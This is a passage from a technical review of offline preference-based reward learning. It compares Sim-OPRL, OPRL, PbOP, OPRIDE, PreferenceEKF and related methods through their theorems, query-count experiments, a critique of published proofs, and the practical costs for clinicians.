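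1. It trains five reward networks on different resamples of the answers so far.
2. For each reward network R̂ᵢ, it trains a policy in P̂ with the reward R̂ᵢ(s, a) − λ_T · u_T(s, a). These five policies are the candidates for the best policy.
3. It generates ten simulated rollouts of each candidate in P̂.
4. Among the pairs of rollouts from different candidates, it picks the pair with the greatest *preference uncertainty*.
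5. A person compares the two rollouts, and the learner adds the answer to its data.

At the end, it trains one more policy in P̂, with the reward

R̂(s, a) − λ_R · u_R(s, a) − λ_T · u_T(s, a),

where R̂ is the average of the five reward networks and u_R is the largest difference between any two of them. If u_R and u_T are at least as large as the actual errors, no policy's penalized return exceeds its true return.

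Preference uncertainty corresponds to PbOP's preference bonus, but uses the five reward networks instead of all plausible preference functions. Suppose one network estimates the first chart's return to be 0.8 above the second's, and another estimates it to be 0.4 below. The sigmoid converts these differences into probabilities of 0.69 and 0.40, a gap of 0.29. If the networks instead put the first chart 5 and 8 ahead, their estimates are further apart, but the probabilities are 0.993 and 0.9997, a gap of less than 0.01. The rule therefore avoids pairs in which all the networks put the same trajectory far ahead, as well as pairs of identical trajectories.

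This selection is policy-based because each rollout comes from a candidate policy that would be the best choice, after the dynamics penalty, if one of the reward networks were right. IDRL uses a similar set of candidate policies to choose its queries, but it trains and runs those policies in the environment.

Five networks only roughly approximate the full set of plausible reward functions. If all five similarly overestimate the reward for a bad outcome, the selection rule won't prioritize asking anyone for feedback on it.

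### Optimism about the reward, pessimism about the dynamics

Sim-OPRL is optimistic about the reward, so a policy becomes a candidate if at least one reward network rates it best. An overestimate does little lasting harm because the person sees the policy's rollouts, and an unfavourable answer lowers the estimate.

A clinician's answer to a query cannot correct the transition model. Suppose one reward network estimates an expected return of 0.9 for a plan with a rare drug and 0.6 for a plan with a common drug. The penalties for uncertain dynamics are 0.5 and 0.1, so the penalized returns are 0.4 and 0.5, and the plan with the common drug becomes the candidate. A clinician could confirm that 0.9 is the right return for the predicted course under the rare drug. But the same penalty applies when the final policy is chosen, so that plan would still be rejected and the query would not have helped.

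An online learner would add the penalties instead of subtracting them, score the plans at 1.4 and 0.7, and try the rare drug to find out what it does.

### What a false model does to the answers

Errors in the transition model change which trajectories the person sees, but they do not make the answers false. In the Bradley-Terry model, an answer depends only on the returns of the two trajectories, and the reward function assigns a return to any sequence of states and actions, even an impossible one. For example, if the transition model wrongly predicts that a drug cures low oxygen, a clinician who prefers the trajectory with the cured patient still correctly indicates that normal oxygen is better.

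But the error can waste the query. Suppose the drug actually leaves many patients with low oxygen but normal blood pressure. The learner then needs feedback on how a clinician weighs the two readings. If no simulated rollout contains that combination, the learner may use its whole budget without querying it.

This assumes that people judge the chart as drawn. A clinician who knows that the drug does not raise oxygen might distrust the chart, or ignore the predicted result and judge the decision to give the drug. The model's error would then affect the answers. Pace and colleagues compute the answers from the true reward function, so this cannot happen in their experiments.

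### Two guarantees side by side

Pace and colleagues use the same framework to analyse queries from the offline data (OPRL) and queries from simulated rollouts (Sim-OPRL). The methods differ only in the source of the trajectory pairs. Both turn the answers into a policy with a max-min rule like FREEHAND's. With high probability, the policy's suboptimality is at most the sum of the two terms in that method's row.

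| Source of the pairs | Dynamics term | Reward term |
|---|---|---|
| Records (Theorem 5.1) | ε_T | 2α · κ · C_R · √(c_R · log(𝒩_R/δ) / N_p) |
| Simulated rollouts (Theorem 6.1) | ε_T | 2κ · √(c_R · log(𝒩_R/δ) / N_p) |

N_p is the number of answers, 𝒩_R is the bracketing number of the reward class, and c_R is a constant. The factor α is 1 for random pairs and, according to the theorem, at most 1 for uncertainty-based selection. The dynamics term ε_T, with the coefficient C_T, is the same as in the earlier discussion of pessimism.

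C_R again measures how poorly the recorded pairs cover the best policy. Pace and colleagues define it slightly differently from Zhan and colleagues, as the average preference uncertainty between the best policy and a reference, divided by the average preference uncertainty over recorded pairs.

To see why C_R disappears, write V(π; R, P) for the expected return of policy π with the true reward and dynamics, and R₋ and P₋ for the worst-case ones. For recorded pairs, the proof bounds the suboptimality by

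[V(π\*; R₋, P) − V(π\*; R₋, P₋)] + [V(π\*; R, P) − V(π\*; R₋, P)].

The second bracket is the reward error along the best policy's path in the real environment. The answers are about recorded trajectories, which may look quite different from that path, and C_R accounts for the error this difference can add.

For simulated pairs, the proof introduces π_off, the policy that would be best in the worst-case model if the learner knew the true reward. The bound becomes

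[V(π\*; R, P) − V(π\*; R, P₋)] + [V(π_off; R, P₋) − V(π_off; R₋, P₋)].

The reward error now concerns π_off in the model, where the learner can generate any number of rollouts. With high probability, the true reward is in the confidence set, so π_off is one of the candidates. The learner queries the two candidates with the greatest preference uncertainty, so no pair that includes π_off is more uncertain than the queried pair. The ratio that C_R measured is therefore at most 1.

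In the two-treatment example from Zhan and colleagues, it is impossible to learn from recorded pairs which treatment works, so C_R is infinite. Sim-OPRL can simulate "A, then A" and "B, then B", because the example has only one state and therefore no dynamics to learn. Their returns differ by 2, so a person who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the better one 88% of the time. The majority of three answers is right 96% of the time.

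### What the error in the dynamics costs

The two terms of Theorem 6.1 add up, so the dynamics error uses up part of the suboptimality that the user is willing to accept. If the target is ε, the reward term must fit into what remains, ε − ε_T. Since the reward term shrinks as 1/√N_p, the number of queries is of the order of

1 / (ε − ε_T)².

With a target of 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, this gives the following numbers of queries, relative to a dynamics error of 5.

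| Dynamics error ε_T | Left for the reward | Relative number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 15 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.25 |
| 15 | 5 | 9 |
| 19 | 1 | 225 |

Raising the dynamics error from 5 to 15 multiplies the number of queries by nine. At an error of 20 or more, the theorem gives no guarantee, however many queries people answer. Better offline data can therefore greatly reduce the number of queries people need to answer, and the reduction is largest when the model is barely accurate enough.

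The first row applies when the learner already knows the dynamics, as in text generation. Pace and colleagues suggest that language models could benefit from the same approach, but they have not tested this. Current methods for language models often choose comparisons based on uncertainty, and comparing simulated responses from near-optimal policies might require fewer preference labels.

Pace and colleagues define ε_T as the suboptimality of a pessimistic offline learner that knows the true reward, and they aim for a suboptimality no smaller than this. However, they also give a counterexample showing that ε_T is not a lower bound on the suboptimality a learner can reach with preference answers.

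| | Drug 1 | Drug 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of success | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Estimated chance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Margin of error | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Worst-case chance | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A pessimistic learner given the true reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure, chooses drug 2, so ε_T is 0.4. If the reward is unknown and either outcome might be worth nothing, both drugs have a worst-case value of zero. If the learner then happens to break the tie in favour of drug 1, its suboptimality is zero.

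Here the less informed learner does better, but only by luck. The formula gives the number of answers sufficient for the guarantee, but a learner may occasionally reach the target with fewer answers, or even when ε_T is above the target.

### A check of the proof

The following check of the reward terms is my own and is unpublished. Two steps in the proof of Theorem 6.1 seem to make the bound too small.

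The first involves the maximum over reward functions. Maximum likelihood guarantees that *each* plausible reward function predicts the answers to the queried pairs well on average. The proof requires a bound on the average preference uncertainty, which takes the maximum over plausible functions separately for each pair. This average can be much larger than the average error of any single plausible function.

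Suppose there are 25 equally common kinds of pair, and the data limit each plausible function's root-mean-square error to 0.1. One function could be wrong by 0.5 on the first kind and exact on the others, since √(0.5²/25) = 0.1. Another could be wrong by the same amount on only the second kind, and so on. Each function satisfies the limit, but some function is wrong by 0.5 on every kind of pair, so the largest error among the functions averages 0.5 across pairs, five times the limit. With rewards that are linear in d features, the same construction gives a factor of √d, which is the largest possible.

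In the second step, the lemma behind the confidence sets assumes independent samples, but the learner chooses each pair based on earlier answers. This is probably easy to fix, because similar results exist for data collected sequentially. The harder problem is that the proof treats all the queries as rollouts of one fixed pair of policies, whereas the answers actually reduce the uncertainty about the first pair until another pair becomes the most uncertain. A proof must bound how often the most uncertain pair can change.

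REGIME's proof bounds the total score of all the pairs that the learner chooses, and this bound grows with the number of features. The Eluder dimension has the same role in *OPRIDE*'s theorem. Both proofs therefore contain a dimension factor that Theorem 6.1 lacks. The table leaves out episode length, discounting and logarithms.

| Guarantee for linear rewards | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| Sim-OPRL, as published | κ²d/ε² |
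| REGIME | κ²d²/ε² |
| *OPRIDE*, as published | κd²/ε² |
| Sim-OPRL, with the extra factor of √d in the reward term | κ²d²/ε² |

In the *OPRIDE* row, one factor of d comes from the Eluder dimension and the other from the size of the reward function class. The published Sim-OPRL bound contains only the second. Adding one factor of √d to the reward term would probably fix both problems, since the arguments for REGIME give that same factor.

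Pace and colleagues say κ²d/ε² matches earlier results for known environments, citing PbOP and *Dueling RL*. For linear preferences, however, the preference terms in those two papers correspond to d², not d. Replacing d with d² would multiply the number of answers by ten for a model with ten features, and by 11,520 for a table of 11,520 separate rewards for the sepsis simulator.

The correction weakens the rate but does not reintroduce C_R, so the theoretical argument for simulated pairs still holds. A dimension factor is finite for any fixed list of features, whereas C_R is infinite in the two-treatment example.

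The claim in Theorem 5.1 that α is at most 1 for uncertainty-based selection has a related weakness. The proof assumes by definition that the queried pairs are more uncertain than the average recorded pair. That holds when the learner chooses a pair, but the bound uses the uncertainty left after all the answers are in, and those answers reduce it most for the pairs the learner asked about. The theorem should therefore not count as proof that uncertainty-based selection can never do worse than random pairs, and it did do worse in Shin and colleagues' traffic task.

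### A version of PbOP that runs

For an online comparison, Pace and colleagues needed a version of PbOP that a computer can execute. The original tests each policy against every other policy, which is infeasible. Their version uses the same five reward networks and the same selection of pairs as Sim-OPRL, with these changes:

- It trains each candidate with the reward R̂ᵢ + λ_T · u_T, so it adds the dynamics penalty that Sim-OPRL subtracts.
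- It generates the ten rollouts of each candidate in the real environment.
- It adds the trajectories that the person compares to its records and trains the transition model further, for 20 steps in the small environments and 200 in the sepsis simulator.

With the sign reversed, the method favors unfamiliar treatments, and the additional transitions show whether those treatments work well. Pace and colleagues note that the original guarantees may not hold for this version. It also differs from PbOP in ways that they do not emphasize. It learns a reward function, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences, and it chooses among the candidates' rollouts by preference uncertainty alone, whereas PbOP also adds uncertainty about the dynamics at that stage.

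The baseline shows how much access to the environment can reduce the number of answers needed, but not how much real experience that takes. Each time the learner selects new pairs, it rolls out five candidates ten times each, for a total of 50 episodes. In the sepsis case, those would be 50 patients receiving treatments that the algorithm chose partly because their effects were uncertain.

### Queries needed in five environments

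The main experiment counts the answers that each method needs to bring its policy within 20 points of the best one, on a scale of normalized returns from 0 to 100. There are five environments:

- The Star MDP is a toy problem with five states, episodes of three steps and 40 recorded trajectories. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the formal name for an environment of states, actions and transition probabilities.)
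- Gridworld is a four-by-four grid with 150 recorded episodes of ten steps. One corner has a reward of 10, a group of cells has a reward of −1, and a cell with a reward of 20 lies behind obstacles that make it unreachable.
- In FourRooms, the learner must find a goal in a maze of four connected rooms. The start and the goal change with every episode.
- HalfCheetah-Random has a million recorded transitions from a half-cheetah that moved at random.
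- The sepsis simulator has the 10,000 recorded episodes described at the beginning.

The two OPRL baselines use the same transition models and penalized final policy as Sim-OPRL, so only the queries differ. This isolates the effect of the queries better than a comparison with the original OPRL, which used other offline algorithms. All answers to the queries came from the true reward function. The table shows averages over six runs with 95% confidence intervals.

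| Environment | Sim-OPRL | Recorded pairs, uncertainty-based | Recorded pairs, random | PbOP (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP | 4 ± 2 | 30 ± 4 | 32 ± 4 | 4 ± 2 |
| Gridworld | 49 ± 7 | 66 ± 7 | 105 ± 11 | 32 ± 4 |
| FourRooms | 41 ± 5 | 53 ± 5 | 92 ± 7 | 25 ± 3 |
| HalfCheetah-Random | 50 ± 10 | 71 ± 8 | 108 ± 9 | 36 ± 3 |
| Sepsis | 225 ± 46 | 642 ± 72 | no number | 75 ± 11 |

The missing number for random pairs on the sepsis task probably means that they never reached the target. Although six runs are not many, Sim-OPRL needs fewer answers than either OPRL method in every environment, and its interval never overlaps with theirs.

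On the Star MDP, Sim-OPRL needs 87% fewer queries than uncertainty-based selection from the offline data. The reduction is 65% on sepsis, but only 23% to 30% on the other three tasks.

The Star MDP suits simulated rollouts especially well. Some of its recorded trajectories lead from the start through a middle state to a state with a negative reward, and the others lead from that bad state through the middle to a good one. Because every recorded trajectory includes the bad state, its reward largely cancels out when a person compares two of them. The learner probably detects that reward only because one move in ten fails, which makes some trajectories stay in the bad state longer than others. Sim-OPRL can join the first half of one route to the second half of the other, creating a route from the start to the good state, and compare it with a route through the bad state.

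Something similar may explain the sepsis result. The doctors in the recorded data act almost optimally, so in many pairs both patients presumably survive. Two survivors have the same return, so comparing them provides little information. Policies trained on mistaken reward functions would produce more deaths in simulation, so those pairs would be more informative. The paper does not test this explanation.

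Some of Sim-OPRL's advantage may also come from a wider search. To limit computation, the uncertainty-based OPRL baseline looked at only 45 pairs for each query. Sim-OPRL's 50 rollouts from five policies give 1,000 pairs in which the two rollouts come from different policies. A larger search would presumably have helped OPRL, although in the two-treatment example even searching all the records would not be enough.

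The table also does not separate the effects of Sim-OPRL's two changes, which are using simulated trajectories and taking them from plausibly optimal policies. A third baseline that simulated arbitrary policies and chose the most uncertain pairs would show how much each change contributes. The closest evidence is an ablation on the Star MDP, where performance fell when the learner compared rollouts of any two candidate policies instead of the most uncertain pair. This suggests that the choice among candidates matters, at least in that environment.

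Online PbOP needed no more answers than Sim-OPRL on any task, and on the sepsis task it needed a third as many. It also reached better final policies because it could improve its transition model. It is unclear how PbOP averaged 75 queries on the sepsis task when the appendix describes batches of 100. The counts may be interpolated, or these runs may have used smaller batches.

No person took part in any of these experiments, so the answers contain no human mistakes, and 225 is the number for an ideal clinician. Real clinicians get tired, disagree with one another, and may find simulated charts strange.

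### Removing the pessimism

Pace and colleagues test the role of pessimism on the Star MDP, where one state is missing from the offline data, so nothing in the data shows how to reach it. A pessimistic learner avoids that state even if it knows the true reward.

In one ablation, the learner chose its queries as usual but trained the final policy on its best estimates of the reward and the dynamics, without any penalty. The policy's return dropped, which agrees with the theory of Zhan and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues. The ablation removes the reward and dynamics penalties at the same time, so it doesn't show how much removing each one contributed to the drop.

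Another ablation kept the penalties in the final policy but trained the candidate policies without the penalty for uncertain dynamics, which amounts to running an online method unchanged in a learned model. This variant also did worse than the full method for the same number of queries. The candidates visited states where the model was unreliable, so the person answered queries about trajectories that the final policy would avoid.

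These results support the design, but the evidence is narrow. The Star MDP has only five states and was designed to include one that is missing from the offline data, which pessimism should avoid. Gridworld would have been a natural second test because it has an unreachable reward of 20, and a model that wrongly predicted a gap in the obstacles would lead an incautious planner towards that reward. The paper reports no ablations on the sepsis simulator, where the strength of the penalties might matter most.

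Since the theory gives no usable values for that strength, Pace and colleagues set λ_T to 0.5 and λ_R to 0.1 in the two small environments, and both to 1 for sepsis. They do not report searching for better values in the real environment.

### Larger and better records

The formula 1/(ε − ε_T)² predicts that a better transition model reduces the number of queries, and the Star MDP experiments support this. Sim-OPRL needed many more answers to come within 20 points of the best policy when there were few recorded trajectories, and the number fell as the dataset grew. The same was true of uncertainty-based OPRL, which also depends on the transition model to compute its final policy.

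The quality of the offline data also matters. Pace and colleagues varied the behaviour policy from optimal to very poor. Both methods needed the fewest answers when the records came from a nearly optimal policy, and more as the records moved away from the best policy's path. A perfectly optimal policy was an exception. Its records contain almost no variation in actions, so the learner cannot see the effects of other actions or make useful comparisons.

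The models were most accurate when the offline data was of intermediate quality, and so most varied, but this data did not lead to the best policies. Pace and colleagues measured accuracy over all possible transitions and over random pairs of trajectories, whereas finding a good policy requires accurate models mainly along the best policy's path. IDRL's experiments showed the same for the reward model alone.

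The half-cheetah experiments compared three standard datasets: one from random actions, one from a medium-quality policy, and one mixing medium and expert behaviour. The table shows the number of queries needed to reach the target and the normalized return after 30 queries.

| Records | Measure | Recorded pairs, random | Recorded pairs, uncertainty-based | Sim-OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Queries | 108 ± 9 | 71 ± 8 | 50 ± 10 |
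| Medium | Queries | 63 ± 8 | 49 ± 6 | 36 ± 8 |
| Medium and expert | Queries | 47 ± 8 | 45 ± 6 | 30 ± 8 |
| Random | Return after 30 | 17 ± 7 | 47 ± 10 | 49 ± 9 |
| Medium | Return after 30 | 43 ± 6 | 63 ± 6 | 69 ± 7 |
| Medium and expert | Return after 30 | 57 ± 6 | 72 ± 6 | 80 ± 6 |

Every method needs fewer queries when the offline data is better. Sim-OPRL needs 20 fewer with mixed expert data than with random data, which is about how many fewer it needs than uncertainty-based OPRL on the random data. The reduction is larger when pairs are chosen at random, from 108 queries to 47.

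With a fixed budget of 30 queries, the advantage of simulated pairs is less clear. Sim-OPRL has the highest average return on all three datasets, but its intervals always overlap with those of uncertainty-based OPRL, and the two differ by only 2 points on the random data. Both methods achieve much higher returns than choosing pairs at random, so choosing pairs carefully matters more than simulating them for a half-cheetah with a small budget.

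As noted earlier, some offline algorithms trained on medium-quality data from this robot do almost as well with a constant reward as with the true one, and Pace and colleagues don't report a control with a wrong reward. The large gaps between the query methods suggest that the answers matter in their set-up, but the experiments don't show what return the penalties and the good records would produce on their own.

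## How the methods compare

Sim-OPRL and OPRL differ mainly in where their pairs come from. But most methods differ in several ways, so the table below classifies eight of them by the four choices described at the start.

| Method | Source of the pairs | Selection | Uncertainty about the dynamics | Final policy | Guarantee | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PbOP | Real environment | Policy-based | Optimism | No separate step | Yes | None of the original algorithm |
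| REGIME | Real environment | Uncertainty-based, before any answers | Explores first, then trusts the model | Best in the model under the fitted reward | Yes | No |
| IDRL | Mostly the real environment | Policy-based | Ignores it | Trains in the environment on the average reward | No | Yes |
| MoP-RL | Simulated rollouts | Uncertainty-based | Trusts the model | Replans in the model at every real step | No | Yes |
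| FREEHAND | Records | None | Pessimism | Best worst-case return | Yes | No |
| OPRL | Records | Random or uncertainty-based | Depends on the offline algorithm | Offline algorithm on relabelled records | Only for a later variant | Yes |
| Sim-OPRL | Simulated rollouts | Policy-based | Pessimism | Best in the model after penalties | For an idealized version | Yes |
| OPRIDE | Records | Disagreement about value | Offline algorithm plus a smaller discount | Offline algorithm on relabelled records | For a different algorithm | Yes |

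Of the four online methods (the first four rows), only PbOP is optimistic about the dynamics, and none is pessimistic. REGIME prevents errors by exploring thoroughly beforehand, while the other three can correct them by acting in the environment. All four offline methods have some protection against unfamiliar actions, though OPRL inherits its protection from an existing algorithm. The offline guarantees include a coefficient for how well the records cover the best policy, whereas those for PbOP and REGIME account for the exploration needed.

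The other differences have little to do with access to the environment. Policy-based selection (PbOP, IDRL and Sim-OPRL), uncertainty-based selection and simulated rollouts are each used by some online and some offline methods, and both groups include methods with proofs but no experiments. MoP-RL and OPRIDE differ in the source of the pairs, the selection rule and the policy learner, so comparing them would reveal little about the value of acting in the environment. Pace and colleagues' test of Sim-OPRL against a runnable version of PbOP is the closest to a controlled comparison.

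### Checking the published tables

Pace and colleagues classify earlier work in two tables with four yes-or-no columns: offline, policy-based sampling, robustness guarantees and practical implementation. Most entries match the papers they describe, but some are wrong or need qualification.

*OPRIDE* marks the Preference Transformer as not offline, but the paper's experiments train it on fixed datasets without interacting with the environment, so it should be marked as offline.

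The tick for REGIME under policy-based sampling should be a cross, because REGIME chooses pairs of policies but never uses an answer to rule out a policy.

The cross for OPRL's guarantees is correct for the original paper, but the version that Pace and colleagues analyse does have a guarantee. Sim-OPRL has ticks for both a guarantee and an implementation, but the guarantee applies to one version and the implementation is of another.

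Neither table includes IDRL, although Sim-OPRL adopts IDRL's method of building candidate policies. IDRL would have ticks only for policy-based sampling and practical implementation. The omission matters because Pace and colleagues cite IDRL and PbOP as theoretical and empirical evidence that uncertainty-based selection is often inferior. The bounds in the PbOP paper do not compare the two kinds of selection, and the paper has no experiments, so the empirical support comes from IDRL, whose results with neural networks were mixed.

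Like OPRIDE, IDRL was designed to seek information about the optimal policy rather than the reward function. The related-work section of *OPRIDE* mistakenly presents this as a difference between the two methods.

### Does choosing queries pay?

In the experiments of Pace and colleagues, selecting from the records by uncertainty required 34% to 42% fewer answers than selecting at random in Gridworld, FourRooms and the half-cheetah task. In the *OPRIDE* ablation, selecting by reward disagreement scored slightly below random selection on average. Both groups describe their baseline as the method of Shin and colleagues, whose own results were mixed.

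*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) provides a larger test of uncertainty-based selection. Its method, PreferenceEKF, changes how the learner represents its uncertainty about the reward by using an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is the reward network's weights, and each answer is a measurement.

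The filter keeps a Gaussian distribution over the network's weights and updates it after every answer, without retraining on old ones. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units has at least 4,096 weights, so a full covariance matrix would have more than 16 million entries. PreferenceEKF therefore restricts the distribution to 200 directions, which it finds by training the network briefly on eight answered queries and taking the main directions in which the weights moved. The covariance matrix then has 40,000 entries, and the program can draw as many plausible reward networks as it needs with little computation.

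Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways of representing uncertainty:

- an ensemble of five networks
- dropout
- the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the best-fitting weights
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random-sampling method, applied to the network's last layer

The experiments used 12 D4RL datasets, which cover simulated running and walking, pen twirling with a robot hand, and maze navigation. Each method started with the same eight answers and then received 60 more about pairs of 50-step segments, chosen from a pool of 150,000 pairs. A program generated the answers from the true reward, and roughly 5% to 15% of them were wrong.

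Zhou and Biyik ran every method with random queries and with the queries of highest information gain, using 12 random seeds per dataset. They measured how well the reward model predicted 3,000 unseen answers over the course of learning, as a normalized area under the curve. The table shows how much choosing queries by information gain, rather than at random, added to this score.

| Representation of uncertainty | Gain over random queries | p-value |
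|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

Choosing queries clearly helped three of the five representations. It helped the ensemble most, which OPRL, Sim-OPRL and OPRIDE all use. But changing the representation helped more. When both used chosen queries, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 above the ensemble, so it must have scored about 0.04 above the ensemble with chosen queries even when its own were random. PreferenceEKF already had part of this lead before the first of the 60 queries, because it often made better predictions right after the initial eight answers.

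Zhou and Biyik then used each reward model to label its dataset, and trained a policy with implicit Q-learning for a million steps. They repeated this with five seeds and tested the policies in the real environment. Averaged over the 12 datasets, the policies performed similarly across all the reward models, whether the queries were random or chosen. They did as well as policies trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. Large differences in how well the reward models predicted answers had almost no effect on the policies.

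Choosing queries may still be useful despite this result. If 68 answers to random queries are enough to come close to the performance achieved with the true reward, a better selection rule can barely improve the policy. The study also did not test policy-based selection, since all five methods were designed to gain information about the reward model's weights.

### Why the results differ

On some of these datasets, policies may perform almost as well without a reward. Shin and colleagues discarded 12 of their 17 datasets for this reason, whereas Zhou and Biyik averaged over all 12 of theirs. Zhou and Biyik also trained policies with a zero reward and report that these set the lower limit on performance for most tasks. However, the size of the gap between that limit and performance with the true reward matters for each dataset, because averaging in datasets with small gaps hides any benefit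 from better queries.

This explanation does not work as well for *OPRIDE*, whose datasets contain mostly poor behaviour. Its value-based rule far outperformed random selection with the same policy learner, so the choice of queries mattered on those tasks, but disagreement about the reward was a poor way to choose them.

The small budget may be one reason. After a handful of answers, the networks probably disagree as much because of their random starting weights as because of what the answers leave open. With enough answers, random queries cover everything important. Selection by disagreement should therefore help most at budgets in between, and the three clear gains in Pace and colleagues' results come from runs of about 50 to 110 answers. But Shin and colleagues found gains in their mazes with only 10 to 15 answers, so gains are possible with a small budget.

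The quality of the records and the way a study measures success also matter. The table below shows the results for uncertainty-based selection minus those for random selection in Pace and colleagues' half-cheetah experiments.

| Records | Answers saved in reaching the target | Lead in return after 30 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37 | 30 points |
| Medium | 14 | 20 points |
| Medium and expert | 2 | 15 points |

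Choosing queries helps most when the recorded data is poor. On the mixed expert data, it barely reduces the number of answers needed to reach the target, but it shows a substantial benefit when the methods are compared after 30 answers.

"Uncertainty-based selection" also covers several rules for choosing queries. When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with disagreement or with plain uncertainty about the answer, the two best representations no longer benefited from choosing queries. On two datasets, PreferenceEKF did much worse with disagreement than its average suggests. Pace and colleagues use another rule, preference uncertainty. The failure of one rule is therefore weak evidence against the others.

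The offline learner probably matters at least as much. Implicit Q-learning learns from recorded actions, so an error in the reward can change only how much weight each action receives. A planner that searches a transition model, as in Pace and colleagues' experiments, can select whatever the reward model overrates, so better queries should help it more. None of these studies compared the two learners on the same queries, but Shin and colleagues found that changing the offline algorithm alone reversed the ranking of random and disagreement-based query selection in the mazes.

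Uncertainty-based selection often produces a better reward model but only sometimes a better policy. Policy-based selection has a better record in these experiments, as one would expect, since it avoids questions that cannot change the policy. However, most of that evidence comes from the people who proposed the methods, and IDRL did worse than random selection on the half-cheetah.

### Two missing comparisons

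The papers introducing Sim-OPRL and OPRIDE both report a large advantage over OPRL, but they don't show which of the two methods is better. The main experiments in *OPRIDE* do not include Sim-OPRL, and Pace and colleagues published Sim-OPRL before OPRIDE appeared. Both papers use the half-cheetah task, but with different policy learners, so their scores are not comparable. A fair test would give both methods the same recorded data, number of preference answers and final policy learner. It should include a task whose dynamics are hard to model, where Sim-OPRL might fail, and a task whose recorded pairs give little information about the reward, where OPRIDE might fail.

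There is also little evidence from human answers. In Shin and colleagues' maze study, where six people answered the queries, choosing queries by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. Zhou and Biyik tested their five methods on comparisons that other researchers had collected from crowd workers, and none of the methods predicted the answers well or benefited from choosing queries. They suspect that the workers disagreed with one another, which a model of a single person's preferences cannot represent. OPRIDE beat OPRL and IDRL on all five Atari games with human answers, but the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from its queries and how much from its discount rule. Sim-OPRL has not been tested with human answers.

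### What each method demands of a user

| Method | Interaction | People's time | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PbOP | Two episodes per query, often with unfamiliar actions | On call throughout | Infeasible as written |
| REGIME | Exploration of the whole environment, then two episodes per query | One batch at the end | Infeasible in general |
| IDRL | Enough to train and test many policies | On call throughout | Up to 40 hours per run in the corridor task |
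| MoP-RL | Exploration, then more episodes while people answer | On call throughout | Planning at every step |
| FREEHAND | None | None beyond the answers already in the data | Infeasible in general |
| OPRL | None | Repeated rounds, or one batch if the pairs are random | One policy at the end |
| Sim-OPRL | None | Repeated rounds, with simulated trajectories to judge | Five candidate policies per round |
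| OPRIDE | None | One query at a time | About an hour for ten queries |

An online method is the natural choice where acting is easy and safe, as in a computer game, because it needs fewer answers and can correct its own model. The methods in the first four rows of the table are unsuitable for a hospital, however few answers they need, because of the interaction they require.

The time people must give depends on how long each answer takes and how long they wait between answers, as well as on the number of answers. If a clinician needs two minutes to compare two sepsis charts, Sim-OPRL's 225 answers take seven and a half hours, and the 642 for uncertainty-based OPRL take more than 21 hours. The clinician must also wait between answers if the program retrains after each one. Pace and colleagues reduce the waiting by collecting sepsis answers in batches of 100, so 225 answers require three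 rounds. However, the program can't use answers from a batch to choose other queries in that batch.

A better representation of uncertainty could also shorten the user's wait. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, learning the reward with chosen queries took about 12 minutes with PreferenceEKF, roughly five times as long with the ensemble, and 13 hours with Markov chain Monte Carlo. But PreferenceEKF is sensitive to its noise settings, so a user might spend some of the saved time tuning them.

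Computing power is not the main obstacle for the practical offline methods. The experiments in Pace and colleagues' paper took less than 72 hours in total on two 64-core processors or one ordinary graphics card. Larger problems would need more computing power, especially with Sim-OPRL, which trains new candidate policies in every round.

All four offline methods need records that cover good behaviour. OPRL and OPRIDE also need pairs of records that differ in ways that matter to the person giving preferences, while Sim-OPRL needs enough data to learn a reliable transition model. A user with many records of competent but uniform treatment may have trouble meeting either of these additional requirements.

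Before collecting hundreds of answers, a user with recorded treatment data could train one policy with a zero reward and another with a reward learned from a small first batch of answers. If the two policies choose the same treatments in nearly every recorded state, more answers are unlikely to change that learner's policy much. This check requires no new patients, but it does not show whether either policy is good.
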